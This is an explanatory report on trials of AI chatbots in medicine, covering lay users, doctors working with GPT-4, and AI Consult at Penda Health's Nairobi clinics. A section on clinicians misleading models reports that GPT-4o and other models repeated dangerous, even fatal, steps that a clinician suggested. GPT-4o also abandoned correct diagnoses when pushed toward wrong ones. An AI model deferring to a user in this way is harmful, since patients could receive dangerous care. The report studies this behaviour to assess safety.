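The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that ChatGPT's current models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions should lead people to leave out fewer symptoms, but they may not help people recognise the right suggestion. If a newer model named a relevant condition in 95% of conversations and people still accepted half of the right suggestions, they would be right about 47% of the time, roughly level with the control group. A better chatbot might also explain its suggestions more clearly, which would raise the share that people accept. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with the models of late 2026, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

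Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford, objected that people may ask about a made-up illness differently than they would about their own. A patient in pain knows where it hurts, can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to read the reply carefully than a volunteer paid £2.25. But the participants had a written summary of the symptoms, which real patients lack, and they weren't frightened.

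Ten scenarios are also a small sample. They covered conditions whose symptoms many people recognise or can easily look up, which gives an advantage to a control group with access to a good public health website. A chatbot might help more with rare diseases, or in places without such a website.

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, warned that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The trial supports a narrower claim. It gives little reason to think that chatbots sent people to the wrong place more often than a web search would have, because people with chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as people without. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The trial also measured choices about imaginary illnesses, with nobody's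 health at stake. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models have the knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice" from them.

### Doctors with a chatbot

Doctors should be able to use more of a model's medical knowledge than patients can, because they know which details matter and can judge a suggested diagnosis. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this in a trial in late 2023, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as UpToDate and Google, and half had only the usual resources. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

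For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was two percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

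The score for GPT-4 alone is less certain than the comparison between the two groups of doctors. It comes from three runs on the same six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over the doctors who worked without it runs from 2 to 30 points. More than half of the marks were for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a model can do far faster than a doctor with ten minutes per case. The researchers had also refined their prompt, while the doctors received no special training in prompting.

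Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might have done better with training in prompting the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not test any explanation for the gap. A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with doctors could close the gap. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they received its opinion before or after forming their own, but the doctor and AI together still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

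Results have varied with the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors made decisions about patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored significantly higher. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, gives the percentage scores for both GPT-4 trials and for a trial of a tuned version of PaLM 2.

| Task | Doctors with usual resources | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
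|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning (50 doctors, GPT-4) | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Decisions about care (92 doctors, GPT-4) | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 |
| Listing diagnoses for NEJM cases (20 doctors, PaLM 2) | 44.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 |

Doctors with GPT-4 did almost as well as GPT-4 alone on decisions about care, though they took longer than doctors without it. In their NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues found that doctors wrote better plans with AI but still scored below the leading models.

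Less experienced users may gain more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Among students with the model, 85.3% identified a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare blood vessel disease, while none of the other students did. The students probably had few ideas of their own to weigh against the model's, which helps when the model is right.

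### Believing a wrong answer

Doctors also have to reject bad advice, and showing them sources can make that harder. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology doctors and an assistant that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could change their own.

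Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a doctor was right and the assistant wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly vary the quality of the sources. Doctors who were already unsure may have been more willing to see support in them. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so some of the overall gain could have come from a second look. But doctors abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers, which is worrying because many doctors would regard checking the sources as the safe way to use such a tool.

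### When the doctor misleads the model

Doctors also influence the models. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first analysed a case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and proposed next steps, and was told to do its own analysis anyway. In the expert version, the list included the correct diagnosis. The misleading version left it out and proposed next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest, some of them dangerous. The researchers ran each version 20 times.

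The misleading notes lowered the rate at which models listed the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, and 14 of the 21 configurations did significantly worse. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it fell by 10.4 points without extra reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Expert notes raised the rate by 20.4 points on average, but some of that gain came from models copying the correct diagnosis from the notes.

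The models also repeated dangerous steps that the clinician suggested. Independent clinicians had rated how much harm each step could do. The table shows the percentage of steps that a model repeated in at least one of its 20 runs.

| Potential harm | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8 | 59.3 | 39.0 |
| Moderate | 87.9 | 48.5 | 34.3 |
| Severe | 90.2 | 37.7 | 31.1 |
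| Death | 77.8 | 25.9 | 11.1 |

Counting a step that appears in only one of 20 runs overstates the risk when a doctor asks only once. When Lopez and colleagues counted only steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs, the average for potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. A hospital could apply the same majority vote by running each case several times, but the vote also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that expert clinicians had suggested.

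An easier remedy was to add a sentence in which the clinician admits being unsure. For the three models tested in this part of the study, the added sentence recovered most or all of the diagnostic accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

In a further experiment, GPT-4o abandoned a wrong diagnosis every time a clinician argued for the right one, but it also abandoned a right diagnosis 97.0% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on changed its diagnosis much less often, accepting only 26% to 28% of correct arguments and 6% to 7% of wrong ones. A doctor therefore can't treat a model's agreement as independent confirmation, and agreement from a model that usually defers to the doctor is almost no evidence that the diagnosis is right.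 Lopez and colleagues recommend asking such a model for its opinion before offering one's own.

The researchers invented the misleading clinician, so the experiment does not show how often real doctors mislead a model. But GPT-4o also copied from notes that doctors had written in the *From Tool to Teammate* trial. After it saw the notes, the share of its lists that had at least three diagnoses in common with the doctor's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

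### Models in working clinics

Google has tested a chatbot with a small number of real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors at one hospital watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the chatbot improved care. Google's parent company funded the study.

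Much more evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit, and they can ignore its comments.

In the original version, the officer had to press a button to get advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, and 3.4% of responses contained a hallucination. In one, the model took "FGC", short for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. Another 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice, which officers adopted fully or partly in 67 cases. The tool helped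 reduce a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 cases. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

In 2025, Penda introduced a version of its tool that checks each stage of the visit automatically. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns, and a red alert that the officer must read before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, which is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

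OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in this study. The reviewers judged written records rather than the care itself, so some of the improvement may have been in how well officers kept records.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

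Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The trial provides no firm evidence that the tool prevented treatment failures, but a large effect is unlikely, since the researchers' estimates ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

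Reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly. But the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of what they rated may have been GPT-4o's writing. The tool made no clear difference to how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, to the treatment of high blood pressure or to patients' satisfaction.

In the same trial, a panel judged 91.8% of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought the officer's decision to follow or disregard the advice was justified in 28.4% of cases. As in the Oxford trial, the model often had the right information and the person didn't use all of it.

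A trial of this size would miss most rare benefits and harms. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Finding such a defect could change a child's life but would barely affect a clinic's average rate of treatment failure over two weeks.

The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group shows the problem:

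n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, and the constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The researchers chose the trial's size by assuming the tool would halve treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. To detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, they would have needed about 32,000 patients in total, after allowing for the tendency of patients who see the same officer to have similar outcomes.

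Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group. Reviewers found that the tool caused none of these events. Calculations done afterward suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.
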